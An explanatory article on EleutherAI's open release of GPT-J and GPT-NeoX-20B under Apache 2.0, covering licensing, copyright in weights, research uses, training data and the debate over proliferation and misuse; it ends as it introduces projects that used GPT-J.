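# EleutherAI's release of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B under the Apache 2.0 license

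## The two models and their license

GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then generate text. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online, published the first in June 2021 and the second in February 2022. Each time, it put the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, online for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model without its developer's involvement. EleutherAI released both sets under version 2.0 of the Apache License, a 2004 software license that lets people use, change, share and sell a work for any purpose. The best-known models of the time belonged to companies that did not release their weights.

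### GPT-2, GPT-3 and a Discord server

OpenAI, whose work EleutherAI set out to copy, had only recently stopped publishing its models' weights, and had hesitated to publish them even before that. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 GB of internet text, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and offered a much smaller version instead.

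OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, publishing larger and larger versions and watching for harm in between. Models with 124 million, 355 million and 774 million parameters (the learned numbers) came out in February, May and August. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out on November 5, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported that day. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on their own texts) to produce propaganda.

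In June 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 private and sold access through an API, which let customers send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few outsiders had the means to run such large models, and the company could cut off a customer who misused the service but could not control a model it had already published. In September 2020, it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Everyone else had to join a waiting list, which OpenAI abolished on November 18, 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). When GPT-J appeared, researchers therefore still needed OpenAI's approval to work with GPT-3. By the time GPT-NeoX-20B was released, developers in supported countries could sign up without waiting, but the weights were still unavailable to them.

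EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat service. According to a joking retrospective published a year later (EleutherAI, 2021), a few people on someone else's server had read about GPT-3 and wondered, half seriously, whether they could build their own. One of them, Connor Leahy, still had access to Google's TPUs (chips made for machine learning) from earlier work on GPT-2. They opened a server named LibreAI, soon renamed it EleutherAI after the ancient Greek word for liberty, and by their own account did not expect to get very far.

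On January 1, 2021, EleutherAI published the Pile, a training corpus of about 825 GiB of text from 22 sources. In March it released two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The group had thought of these models as exercises and left them on hard drives for months. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times within a few months of release, a response that surprised the group.

### What came with the weights

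GPT-J was largely the work of Komatsuzaki and Ben Wang. Komatsuzaki, who proposed and planned the project, credited Wang with the code and the experiments, and thanked EleutherAI for "general assistance". Training took about five weeks on a pod of Google TPUs and used 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that such models process.

The chips came from the TPU Research Cloud, a Google program for researchers. Clark (2021), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 253*, found it "quite mysterious" that Google supplied computing power for copies of GPT-3 without acknowledging it, and asked whether the company wanted language models to proliferate. According to VentureBeat's *GPT-3's free alternative GPT-Neo is something to be excited about*, the program supports projects on the expectation that they will share their results as open-source code and models, so Google may never have made a decision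 about language models in particular.

GPT-J had no paper of its own, but the project's repository page, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *mesh-transformer-jax*, links to a slim set of weights for running the model and a 61 GB set that includes the optimizer's internal state, which a developer needs to resume training where Wang stopped. It also links to partly trained checkpoints (copies of the weights from earlier in training), a notebook and a web demo. Wang later added a guide to fine-tuning. One line on the page specifically puts the weights under Apache 2.0, which matters because a license on a code repository does not obviously cover weights stored elsewhere.

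GPT-NeoX-20B had a different backer, the cloud company CoreWeave. The day after the Pile came out, EleutherAI announced a deal in which CoreWeave would supply GPUs, the graphics chips used for most AI training. In exchange, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, try to distill the model into one that was cheaper to deploy, and publish the weights for anyone to use. No money changed hands. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed the project for most of 2021.

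*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the machine that CoreWeave eventually built, which had twelve servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, 96 in all. The team trained the model for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or about 472 billion tokens in total. EleutherAI gave the total as 400 billion in a later retrospective. The Pile holds about 300 billion tokens by EleutherAI's count, so the model made roughly one and a half passes through it by the first figure and one and a third by the second. Neither document explains the difference. The model card repeats the paper's step count and batch size, so 400 billion is probably the less precise figure.

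EleutherAI (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B on February 2 but delayed the download for seven days "as a thank you to our generous compute donors". During that week, people could try the model on GooseAI, a hosted service run by CoreWeave and a partner, Anlatan. This gave the donors a short head start in offering it to customers. EleutherAI made the weights free to download on February 9.

The release also included a draft paper, the training and evaluation code, and a datasheet for the Pile. The corpus was already public, though parts of it later drew copyright complaints. Black and colleagues also promised checkpoints from every 1,000 steps, 150 in all from a single training run. In practice, according to the retrospective, the group offered these to anyone who asked and had received "zero serious requests".

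### Who could run them, and how good they were

GPT-NeoX-20B has 20.55 billion parameters, each of which takes two bytes at the usual precision, so running it takes about 41 GB of memory for the weights alone. No ordinary gaming card of 2022 had that much. Black and colleagues recommended either a single A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB, or two RTX 3090 Ti cards with 24 GB each. Either option was expensive for a hobbyist but manageable for a university group.

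GPT-J has 6.05 billion parameters and needs about 12 GB of memory, which one good consumer graphics card could provide. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* reports that Komatsuzaki gave a similar figure when a user asked.

Fine-tuning a model takes far more memory than running it. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers the software library most people use to load these models, explains that a common training method stores four values for each parameter: the weight, its gradient (which records how the weight should move) and two running averages of the gradient. At full precision, each value takes four bytes, so training needs nearly 100 GB for GPT-J and well over 300 GB for GPT-NeoX-20B. The license allowed anyone to fine-tune the larger model, but few people had the hardware to do it this way.

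GPT-J performed close to Curie, a mid-sized GPT-3 model that OpenAI sold through its API. GPT-NeoX-20B performed between Curie and DaVinci, the largest GPT-3 model. The table gives accuracy in percent, without worked examples in the prompt. The figures come from EleutherAI's model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage, PIQA tests physical common sense, TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and ARC tests school science. FairSeq 13B, from researchers at Meta, was the main open competitor.

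| Model | LAMBADA | PIQA | TriviaQA | ARC (Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 68.3 | 75.2 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 69.3 | 76.7 | 19.6 | 33.4 |
| FairSeq 13B | 70.9 | 76.9 | 27.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 72.0 | 77.9 | 25.9 | 38.0 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci | 75.2 | 79.1 | 40.9 | 43.5 |

Black and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B outperformed FairSeq 13B on 22 of 32 evaluations, did worse on four and matched it within the margin of error on six. Scores for both EleutherAI models call for caution because the models may have seen some of the test questions in training. Nobody had removed those questions from the Pile. On the repository page, Wang points to a similar flaw in GPT-3.

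The launch post, where many people first saw GPT-NeoX-20B's results, gave the model an average of 49.3% on standard language tasks, against 50.4% for FairSeq 13B. EleutherAI later traced the shortfall to a bug in the code that merged the model's weights, which had been split across many GPUs for training. The bug had slightly damaged the model. The paper used the unmerged weights and reported better results, but a year later EleutherAI was still hearing from people who thought the model was disappointing.

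The correction went a little too far. In the retrospective, EleutherAI denied that its model trailed FairSeq 13B on LAMBADA and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage. The denial is right for LAMBADA, but the paper reports that even with the undamaged weights, the model was four standard deviations behind on HellaSwag, and calls this loss "largely inexplicable".

An open release's headline score applies only to one model file and one way of marking the answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the group found that grading the full text of an answer instead of its letter raised scores about as much as going from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

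In February 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest language model that anyone could freely download. By the end of that year, it was tied for sixth largest, according to EleutherAI.

### Apache 2.0, clause by clause

The license's central provision is Section 2. In SPDX's reference copy, *Apache License 2.0*, each contributor grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" copyright license to reproduce the work, make derivative works from it, display and perform it in public, sublicense it and distribute it. The list follows the exclusive rights that US law reserves to a copyright owner. *Licence Profile*, a law-journal commentary, calls the grant "far less ambiguous" than the one in the older BSD license, which permits only "redistribution and use". For a model, the right to make derivative works covers fine-tuning, compressing the weights and merging them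 with another model's.

Under Section 3 of the license, each contributor also licenses any of its own patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe, according to ManualsLib's *License Texts*. A user who sues anyone on the claim that the work infringes a patent loses the patent license on the day of filing but keeps the copyright license. It is unclear how much this protected GPT-J's users, because the grant binds only contributors and not outside companies that may hold patents on parts of the design.

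Section 4 of the license sets light conditions. Anyone who passes the work on has to include a copy of the license, keep the existing copyright, patent and attribution notices, carry over the contents of any NOTICE file, and mark the files they have changed. Fine-tuning can change every number in a weight file, so marking the changes amounts to adding a sentence to the documentation. The section does not require anyone to publish their changes, so a company could fine-tune GPT-J, keep the result secret, and sell it under its own terms, provided it kept the notices.

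The license also grants no rights to the licensor's trademarks, provides the work "as is" without warranty, and excludes liability for damage as far as the law allows. If GPT-NeoX-20B generates false information for a customer, the business that deployed it cannot claim compensation from EleutherAI.

The license does not limit what people may do with the work. In the model card for GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI writes that the model "is not intended for deployment as-is" and is unfit for dealing with people unsupervised. It also asks anyone who builds on the model to assess risk and bias for themselves. These statements are advice, though they resemble restrictions. A spammer who ignores them does not violate Apache 2.0, although other laws may well apply.

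The license also gives EleutherAI no way to recall copies. EleutherAI could take the files down or release a later version under stricter terms, but anyone who already had a copy could still use it and pass it on under the original license. A user who removes the required notices violates the license and may be infringing copyright, but this doesn't affect anyone else's rights. OpenAI had cited this loss of control as one of its reasons for the API. The model card recorded 878,866 downloads of GPT-NeoX-20B in one month of 2026, more than four years after its release. The figure counts downloads, not people, but it gives an idea of how widely copies have spread.

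GPT-Neo had carried the MIT License, according to both Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-neo*, which tracks the code repository, and EleutherAI's *gpt-neo-2.7B*, the download page for the larger of the two GPT-Neo models. The MIT License is much shorter than Apache 2.0, at 171 words by the count in Mitchell's *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016). It gives permission to "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" the software, on the single condition that the notice stays with it, and it disclaims any warranty. It contains no express patent license and does not require changes to be marked. It also refers to "software and associated documentation files", an awkward description of a file of weights, while Apache 2.0 uses the broader term "work of authorship".

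Why the license changed from MIT to Apache between March and June 2021 is unknown. No reason appears in Komatsuzaki's post, the repository page, the launch post for GPT-NeoX-20B or the two retrospectives. Black and colleagues write that they wanted a permissive license because they believed open access to large models was critical to research, including research on AI safety, but MIT would have served that purpose equally well. Either license would also have satisfied the sponsors, since Google's program expected open-source results and CoreWeave wanted weights that anyone could use.

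### Whether anyone owns the weights

A copyright license permits what copyright would otherwise forbid. If copyright does not cover model weights, nobody needed such a license to use them. No court had ruled on the question when EleutherAI published its models.

Copyright may not cover model weights, because it protects original expression by a human author. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that labor and expense alone do not earn this protection, and refused it to the alphabetical listings of a telephone directory. An optimization procedure, not a person, set the six billion numbers in GPT-J. Those numbers also serve to make a machine work, and copyright is weakest for functional material. The argument for protection is that people chose the training texts and their proportions, the network's design, and when to stop training, and that these choices shaped the weights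 as a photographer's settings shape a picture. But a photographer has some idea of the picture in advance, whereas nobody at EleutherAI could have predicted a single weight. In the United States, the argument against copyright looks stronger than the argument for it, but the answer may differ elsewhere. The United Kingdom's 1988 copyright act, for instance, provided for works that a computer generates without a human author, and treated whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author.

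If the skeptics are right, the duties to keep notices and mark changes would be hard to enforce for the weights, at least through copyright. EleutherAI could try to argue that downloading the file formed a contract, but a public link that requires no agreement is poor evidence of one. Users would lose very little, since they would be free to do everything the license allows and more. The license would still be of some use to them, because copyright does protect the accompanying code, the patent grant does not depend on copyright, and a publisher would struggle to sue anyone for a use it had publicly permitted. The lack of copyright in the weights would therefore matter much less for a permissive license than for one that forbids particular uses.

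Even if the skeptics are wrong, it is still unclear who could grant the license. Apache 2.0, which O'Reilly's *The Apache License, v1.1 and v2.0* explains line by line, defines the licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorized. For GPT-J that would presumably be Wang, perhaps with Komatsuzaki. The people who wrote the books and web pages in the Pile were not contributors as the license defines the term, and the license does not grant any of their rights.

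The same limit applies to whatever a later developer adds. In March 2023 the software company Databricks fine-tuned GPT-J, by then nearly two years old, to follow instructions and called the result Dolly. Willison (2023) wrote that the raw model had been "extremely difficult to interact with" and that the extra training made it feel much more like ChatGPT. Apache 2.0 allowed Databricks to modify GPT-J and even sell the result. But Databricks had trained Dolly on 52,000 samples from Alpaca, a Stanford project, and Stanford had released those for non-commercial use only. A business that wanted to put Dolly into a product therefore had clear permission to use GPT-J, but no permission to use the fine-tuning data commercially. Willison thought this was a shame and expected someone to produce a freely licensed replacement for the samples before long.

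## Openness as a means to safety research

EleutherAI's main justification for giving its models away was that outsiders could then do research on them, especially on how such systems might become dangerous.

### The argument for release

In *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021), EleutherAI took seriously the possibility that the first AI able to transform society would be little more than a scaled-up transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. If so, existing language models were early versions of a dangerous AI, and researchers could learn about later versions by studying them. GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of GPT-3's size were safe enough to release. It saw a chance to do safety research before models became truly dangerous, and wanted researchers without much money to take part.

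EleutherAI argued that safety research such as interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes internally, requires access to the model's weights. An API returns only text. EleutherAI also argued that the research needed large models, because some abilities are barely noticeable in small ones. The essay's example is few-shot learning, in which a model answers better after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt.

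By this argument, a released model should therefore be large enough to be informative and small enough to be harmless, but the essay is vague about the upper limit. EleutherAI would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, since nobody could know what it might do. That is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, so people could still disagree about a wide range of smaller models.

Black and colleagues also argued that only large organizations had the newest models, and that far fewer of those organizations' researchers worked on ethics or alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) than on new capabilities, though the paper gives no head counts. They reasoned that a public release would mostly help people with less money and equipment, because the leading companies already had better models. They hoped that experiments on GPT-NeoX-20B would carry over to later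 systems, though they did not think the model itself needed aligning. Their suggestions included reverse-engineering the network, using it to judge whether another system's behavior fits human values, and making it write out its reasoning in steps.

EleutherAI made a separate argument that openness helps researchers in AI ethics, who study the harm that present systems do. These researchers need to examine datasets, test what models can do and check how companies evaluate and deploy them, and a company that controls access can prevent all of this. GPT-3 was the only larger model open to the public, but researchers had to pay for it and could not see its training data. This argument is easier to accept than the one about alignment because it does not rest on a forecast, but it assumes that the open models resemble the commercial ones closely enough for findings to transfer.

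### Three studies

Three papers that first appeared in February 2022, the month of GPT-NeoX-20B's release, show what researchers did with the earlier models. They are favorable examples, since *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman's statement to a US Senate forum as EleutherAI's executive director, links to all three as research that used the group's models.

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model that gives correct products has learned to multiply. A model that had learned the procedure would do about equally well on common and rare numbers. They counted how often each integer of up to six digits occurs in the Pile, then gave GPT-J and two GPT-Neo models thousands of problems such as 23 times 18. Their main measure was the gap in accuracy between problems whose first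 number was in the most common tenth and those whose first number was in the rarest tenth. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points, and 88.2% of the addition problems right, with a gap of 16.8 points.

This is a correlation, though, and some of the gap may reflect difficulty, since small and round numbers are both common in writing and easy to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues found almost no gap when the model converted decades to years, which only takes adding a zero. They needed the training data for the counts, but they only had to query the model and never examined its weights.

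In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured how much of its training text a model can reproduce. They called a passage extractable if the model reproduced it exactly when given the text that precedes it in the training data. They took about 500,000 sequences from the Pile, held back the last 50 tokens of each (about 25 words) and compared the model's continuation with the original. A tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points. For GPT-J, the share was 33% with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450.

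These shares are high because Carlini and colleagues chose a sample weighted toward text that appears many times in the Pile. From a random sample, they estimated that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of the Pile. Earlier researchers had manually found only about 600 memorized passages in GPT-2. To check that larger models were not simply better at guessing, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on other text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

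Again, the study required the training data and a way to prompt the model. Carlini and colleagues also had the weights of OPT, a family of models from Meta, but not its exact training set, which overlapped with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model had memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters. Without OPT's training data, the team could not tell whether Meta's careful curation had reduced memorization or slightly different data had led the model to memorize different text. All six researchers were affiliated with Google Research, so they were not the excluded researchers that EleutherAI had in mind.

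Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) needed the weights for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, to find where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They first ran the model normally and recorded its internal states. They then scrambled the subject's name with random noise, so that the model usually got the answer wrong. Finally, they repeated the scrambled run, restoring one internal state at a time to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts in the full version of GPT-2, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

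"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests whether the middle layers store facts by rewriting some of them. Its method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W as a lookup table in which a vector k, representing the subject, retrieves a vector v, representing the fact. ROME replaces W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where C summarizes the table's other keys and Λ is scaled so that k retrieves the new v. This update changes the other entries as little as possible.

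Meng and colleagues inserted 2,000 false facts into GPT-J, one at a time. After an edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the question. On related subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that figure to 10.3%.

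None of this required the Pile, and the team estimated C from Wikipedia text. They did most of the work on GPT-2, which was already public, so they did not need the larger models to make the finding. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B showed a similar pattern of storage, which confirmed it. Showing that the pattern held at 13 times the size did require a large open model.

This work gives mixed support to the claim that researchers need large models. Carlini and colleagues needed a range of sizes, but they left out GPT-NeoX-20B because its tokenizer and training setup differed from those of the smaller models. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) studies the smallest GPT-Neo, which still memorized a lot of text and was easier to examine weight by weight.

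### Unwanted checkpoints and the Pythia models

Black and colleagues had hoped that GPT-NeoX-20B's partly trained checkpoints would help researchers study how models learn. The lack of serious requests for them counts against an argument for openness based on unmet demand. The way they were offered probably discouraged requests, since the full set comes to roughly 6 TB and researchers had to ask for it. The checkpoints also come from a single training run, so they cannot show whether a pattern depends on a model's size.

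*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes a set of models designed for such questions. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. For each dataset, it trained all eight models on the same text in the same order. It published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models under Apache 2.0, along with tools that reconstruct exactly which text a model had been trained on by any given step. According to EleutherAI, two papers cited the models within a week of their release in December 2022.

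Biderman and colleagues also used Pythia to return to the question that Razeghi and colleagues had raised. GPT-J had too few checkpoints to show when a model starts to do better on common terms. In Pythia, this advantage appeared after about 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through, and only clearly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. This is better evidence for the value of size than any of the three earlier studies, although 2.8 billion is far below GPT-NeoX-20B's 20 billion. The team also found that a passage's position in the training order did not affect whether a model memorized it. Retraining models with mostly feminine pronouns in the last part of the data reduced gender bias on a test.

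EleutherAI itself was slow to do the research it had wanted the models for. More than two years after the group's founding, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) wrote in their paper *EleutherAI* that the group's interpretability work was still unpublished. By then, many of its alignment researchers had left for OpenAI or for Conjecture, a company Leahy co-founded.

### Whether supervised access would have been enough

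A company could have supported much of this research without publishing its model. Razeghi and colleagues needed answers to prompts and a count of terms in the training data, both of which a company could supply through a website. The memorization study would have needed training passages as well. The work on editing facts would have required a company to let outsiders read and overwrite the model's internal values, perhaps by running their code on its own machines.

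Outsiders sometimes learned a lot about a model through its API alone. Biderman and colleagues used AI21 Labs' API to extract memorized text from its commercial model Jurassic-1, discovered that the company had trained the model on the Pile, and later confirmed this in private. But they could recognize the text only because the Pile was public.

Companies that offered access to their models at the time usually withheld the training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) tests a filter that stops a model from repeating its training text. The researchers could not apply the filter to the models they had studied first because those models' training sets were secret, so they switched to EleutherAI's models.

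Under supervised access, the company also decides who may ask and what they may ask about, and few companies would welcome a study measuring how much private or copyrighted text their model reproduces. Biderman told the Senate forum that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits, and she objected to relying on auditors whom the companies approve. She gave no figures, and she runs an organization committed to open models. Even so, supervised access could have replaced open release for the first two studies only if a company had let outsiders search its training data, which OpenAI did not offer for GPT-3.

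### The Pile and the price of open data

The Pile made it possible to trace a model's behavior back to its training data. Its sources include medical and physics papers, court opinions, patents, Wikipedia, computer code, film subtitles, chat logs, emails from the bankrupt company Enron, and several collections of books. Biderman told the forum that anyone could search it for their own writing, or check whether a model's output was made up or repeated from the training data. Other developers also used the Pile, including Meta for OPT, and Microsoft and Nvidia for a model with 530 billion parameters.

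Copyright owners could search the Pile just as easily. Much of its text was under copyright, and EleutherAI had no license for that text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pile drew takedown demands under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that lets copyright owners have material removed from websites. It also cites numerous lawsuits against developers of language models, with possible damages in the billions of dollars. Potential plaintiffs have much less evidence to use against a developer that keeps its training data secret.

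Biderman told the forum that "openness is a liability." She said that every month she spoke with another organization that wanted to be more open about its work but was uncomfortable doing so while the law remained unclear. Some companies still published their models' weights but no longer disclosed how they had trained the models. Such releases are of limited use for studies like the first two above, as Carlini and colleagues found with OPT.

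The Common Pile, published in June 2025 by EleutherAI and partners including the University of Toronto and Hugging Face, was an attempt to avoid the problem. It holds about 8 TB of text from 30 sources, all of it in the public domain or under a license that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Kandpal and colleagues left out sources where someone other than the copyright owner might have attached the license, a practice they call license laundering. For YouTube, they picked more than 2,000 channels by hand and transcribed only those channels' openly licensed videos. They also left out Hacker News, a discussion site included in the Pile, because its comments carry no open license.

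They admit that the dataset probably includes some mislabeled text. Many open licenses also require crediting the author, which is simple when someone shares the dataset but hard when a model draws on thousands of documents to write a sentence. An author who chose an open license years ago may never have considered AI training.

To compare datasets, the team trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. A filtered version of the Common Pile beat the original Pile on most tests and three other openly licensed collections on every test. FineWeb, a large collection of unlicensed web text, beat the Common Pile on most tests. The Common Pile did well on school science and academic knowledge but poorly on everyday common sense, perhaps because it contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

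The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma. The first, trained on one trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at code. The second, trained on two trillion, was competitive with Llama 2. The models in these comparisons dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, was better than both Comma models on most tests. Openly licensed text is too scarce to close that gap soon. The team had already repeated some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens.

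## The worry about proliferation

Anyone can download published weights, including people with no interest in safety research. Critics worried that open models would speed up AI development and leave less time to make AI safe. They also worried that such models would help spammers, propagandists and criminals. EleutherAI's answers to these two worries should be judged separately, because the first is mostly about well-funded laboratories and the second is largely about people who could never train a model themselves.

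### Faster AI development

*How harmful are improvements in AI* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tilman Räuker, discusses how safety research can accidentally speed up AI, for instance when a safety team's better training method leaks. It cites EleutherAI as a group that had considered the problem. It does not conclude that all acceleration is wrong. To estimate the size of the safety field, it uses a keyword search that found 533 papers on AI safety from 2021, against 35,000 to 47,000 on machine learning and AI in general. If an open model helped every researcher equally, nearly all the help would go to people working on something other than safety.

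EleutherAI replied in the comments that its models were far behind the best ones and so added very little to AI capabilities. The response was that if safety researchers can benefit from access, anyone else can too.

Black and colleagues had conceded the risk in their February 2022 draft. They wrote that alignment research lagged far behind capabilities research, and that since nobody could halt capabilities research, it made sense to do work that advanced alignment more than capabilities. They thought GPT-NeoX-20B would do so for two reasons. The laboratories pushing hardest on capabilities already had better models, and the most useful thing anyone had learned from large language models was that scaling them up worked at all. Many groups had since written their own code to do this.

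The second reason comes from EleutherAI's 2021 essay, which said that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published the paper. The paper showed that the method was simple, so anyone with enough money could follow it. The essay listed six projects already doing so, including Google's Switch Transformer and the Chinese models PanGu-α and Wudao 2.0. It added that "just about anyone can" build such a model if volunteers with donated computers can.

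The 99% figure is rhetorical, since the essay does not calculate it. The remark about volunteers is also too strong, because EleutherAI's volunteers were unusual and so were their sponsors. On the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a 2022 podcast, Leahy said that when EleutherAI began, only a few dozen people really knew how to build these models, and all of them worked at large corporations. He put the number at perhaps a few hundred by the time of the interview, and called computing power the biggest bottleneck.

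In 2022, Ben Cottier studied the spread of GPT-3-like models for the research organization Rethink Priorities and tried to quantify the effects of publication. His best guesses concern GPT-NeoX-20B and Meta's OPT-175B, two projects that set out to follow GPT-3.

| What other developers did | Effect | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published GPT-3's training settings | Shortened work on GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
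| OpenAI kept GPT-3's training code private | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| OpenAI kept GPT-3's training code private | Delayed OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Nobody offered a large enough dataset with the code to process it | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

All four rows concern how other people's openness helped, or would have helped, EleutherAI and Meta, so they do not measure how much EleutherAI helped anyone else. Meta had more staff and experience, and Cottier thought it lost a quarter as much time to the missing code as EleutherAI did. This suggests that EleutherAI's own code would have helped newcomers most and the leading laboratories least.

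Cottier guessed that effects in that direction were small. He was 90% confident that code published long after the original model speeds up the top developers' next models by no more than a month. He thought published weights sped up work on prompting and fine-tuning, but probably not the development of more advanced models, which depended on computing power and skilled people. The Pile may have saved Meta more than a week on OPT, although Cottier was unsure even of that. These are one researcher's judgments, with wide intervals, but they support EleutherAI's claim about the leading laboratories, though they are less reassuring about everyone else.

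### Arming the wrong people

Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, described the fear of misuse in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), an article about GPT-2. His main example was astroturfing, or faking public support. Someone had flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with fake comments against net neutrality, which were identifiable as fake because nearly all of them followed the same few templates. Varied comments are slow and expensive for people to write, but a language model could produce thousands of short, plausible ones at almost no cost.

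EleutherAI thought the fear was exaggerated. It called language models a "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that nobody had dealt with doctored photographs by banning Photoshop. It also argued that troll farms were already cheap, and that a company could put its model behind a paid API and claim to have helped while the larger problem continued. Zelikman had argued against the Photoshop comparison before EleutherAI made it. He said that people communicate mostly in words and use pictures to back them up, so a flood of fake text would do more damage and leave readers with fewer defenses.

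The essay also argued that withholding a model would stop only people who would cause little of the damage. Its guess was that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of it, and it held that these actors would get the technology whatever EleutherAI did.

Suppose 1,000 people or groups would misuse a language model if they had one, doing 10,000 units of harm in total. Ten of them would do 990 units each, or 99% of the total, and the others would do the remaining 100 units between them. If all ten can train or obtain a similar model anyway, and the others cannot, publishing one adds 100 units, or 1%. If only five of the ten can, publishing adds 5 × 990 + 100 = 5,050 units, just over half. If none can, publishing adds all 10,000.

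Because harm is concentrated among a few actors, the decision to release depends almost entirely on what the worst of them could do without the published model. EleutherAI assumed that these actors were governments and large companies. In the April 2022 version of their paper, Black and colleagues wrote that organizations rich enough to train such models were "overwhelmingly more likely" to do large-scale harm than a random individual. Leahy asked the Open Source Initiative's listeners why anyone would think the Russian government could not do what a few hackers had done. Zelikman had conceded much of this in 2019, when he called it worrying that those with the most to gain from GPT-2 could build their own. He still favored withholding it, partly to give lawmakers time to respond.

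The assumption is reasonable for states but weak for a fraud ring with some money and no engineers. EleutherAI's case for helping researchers also weakens its position here, because the release helps criminals with few resources in the same way. Leahy explained that training a model is very expensive and using a finished one is orders of magnitude cheaper, so the group could pay for training once on behalf of people with few resources.

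### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave this kind of comparison a standard form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that an open model's danger should be measured by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. In their framework, an analyst names the threat, works out how large it already is and how well existing defenses handle it, and only then asks what the open model adds and how hard that addition would be to defend against. The paper found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps, and that for many threats there was too little evidence to tell whether open models increased the risk.

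By this measure, GPT-J probably mattered more than its larger successor. When GPT-J came out in June 2021, the main open alternative in English was the much smaller GPT-Neo. An 11-billion-parameter Megatron model was also available, but Black and colleagues could not get its published code to work and had heard that it was worse than GPT-J. When GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022, a spammer gained little from it because anyone could already download FairSeq 13B, a close rival that needed less memory.

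The measure has a weakness when developers apply it to their own models. If each developer compares its model with the last one released, every step looks small, but enough small steps can still make a dangerous ability available to everyone.

### What people did with GPT-J

Three notorious projects used GPT-J, and they differ a good deal in how much harm they did.

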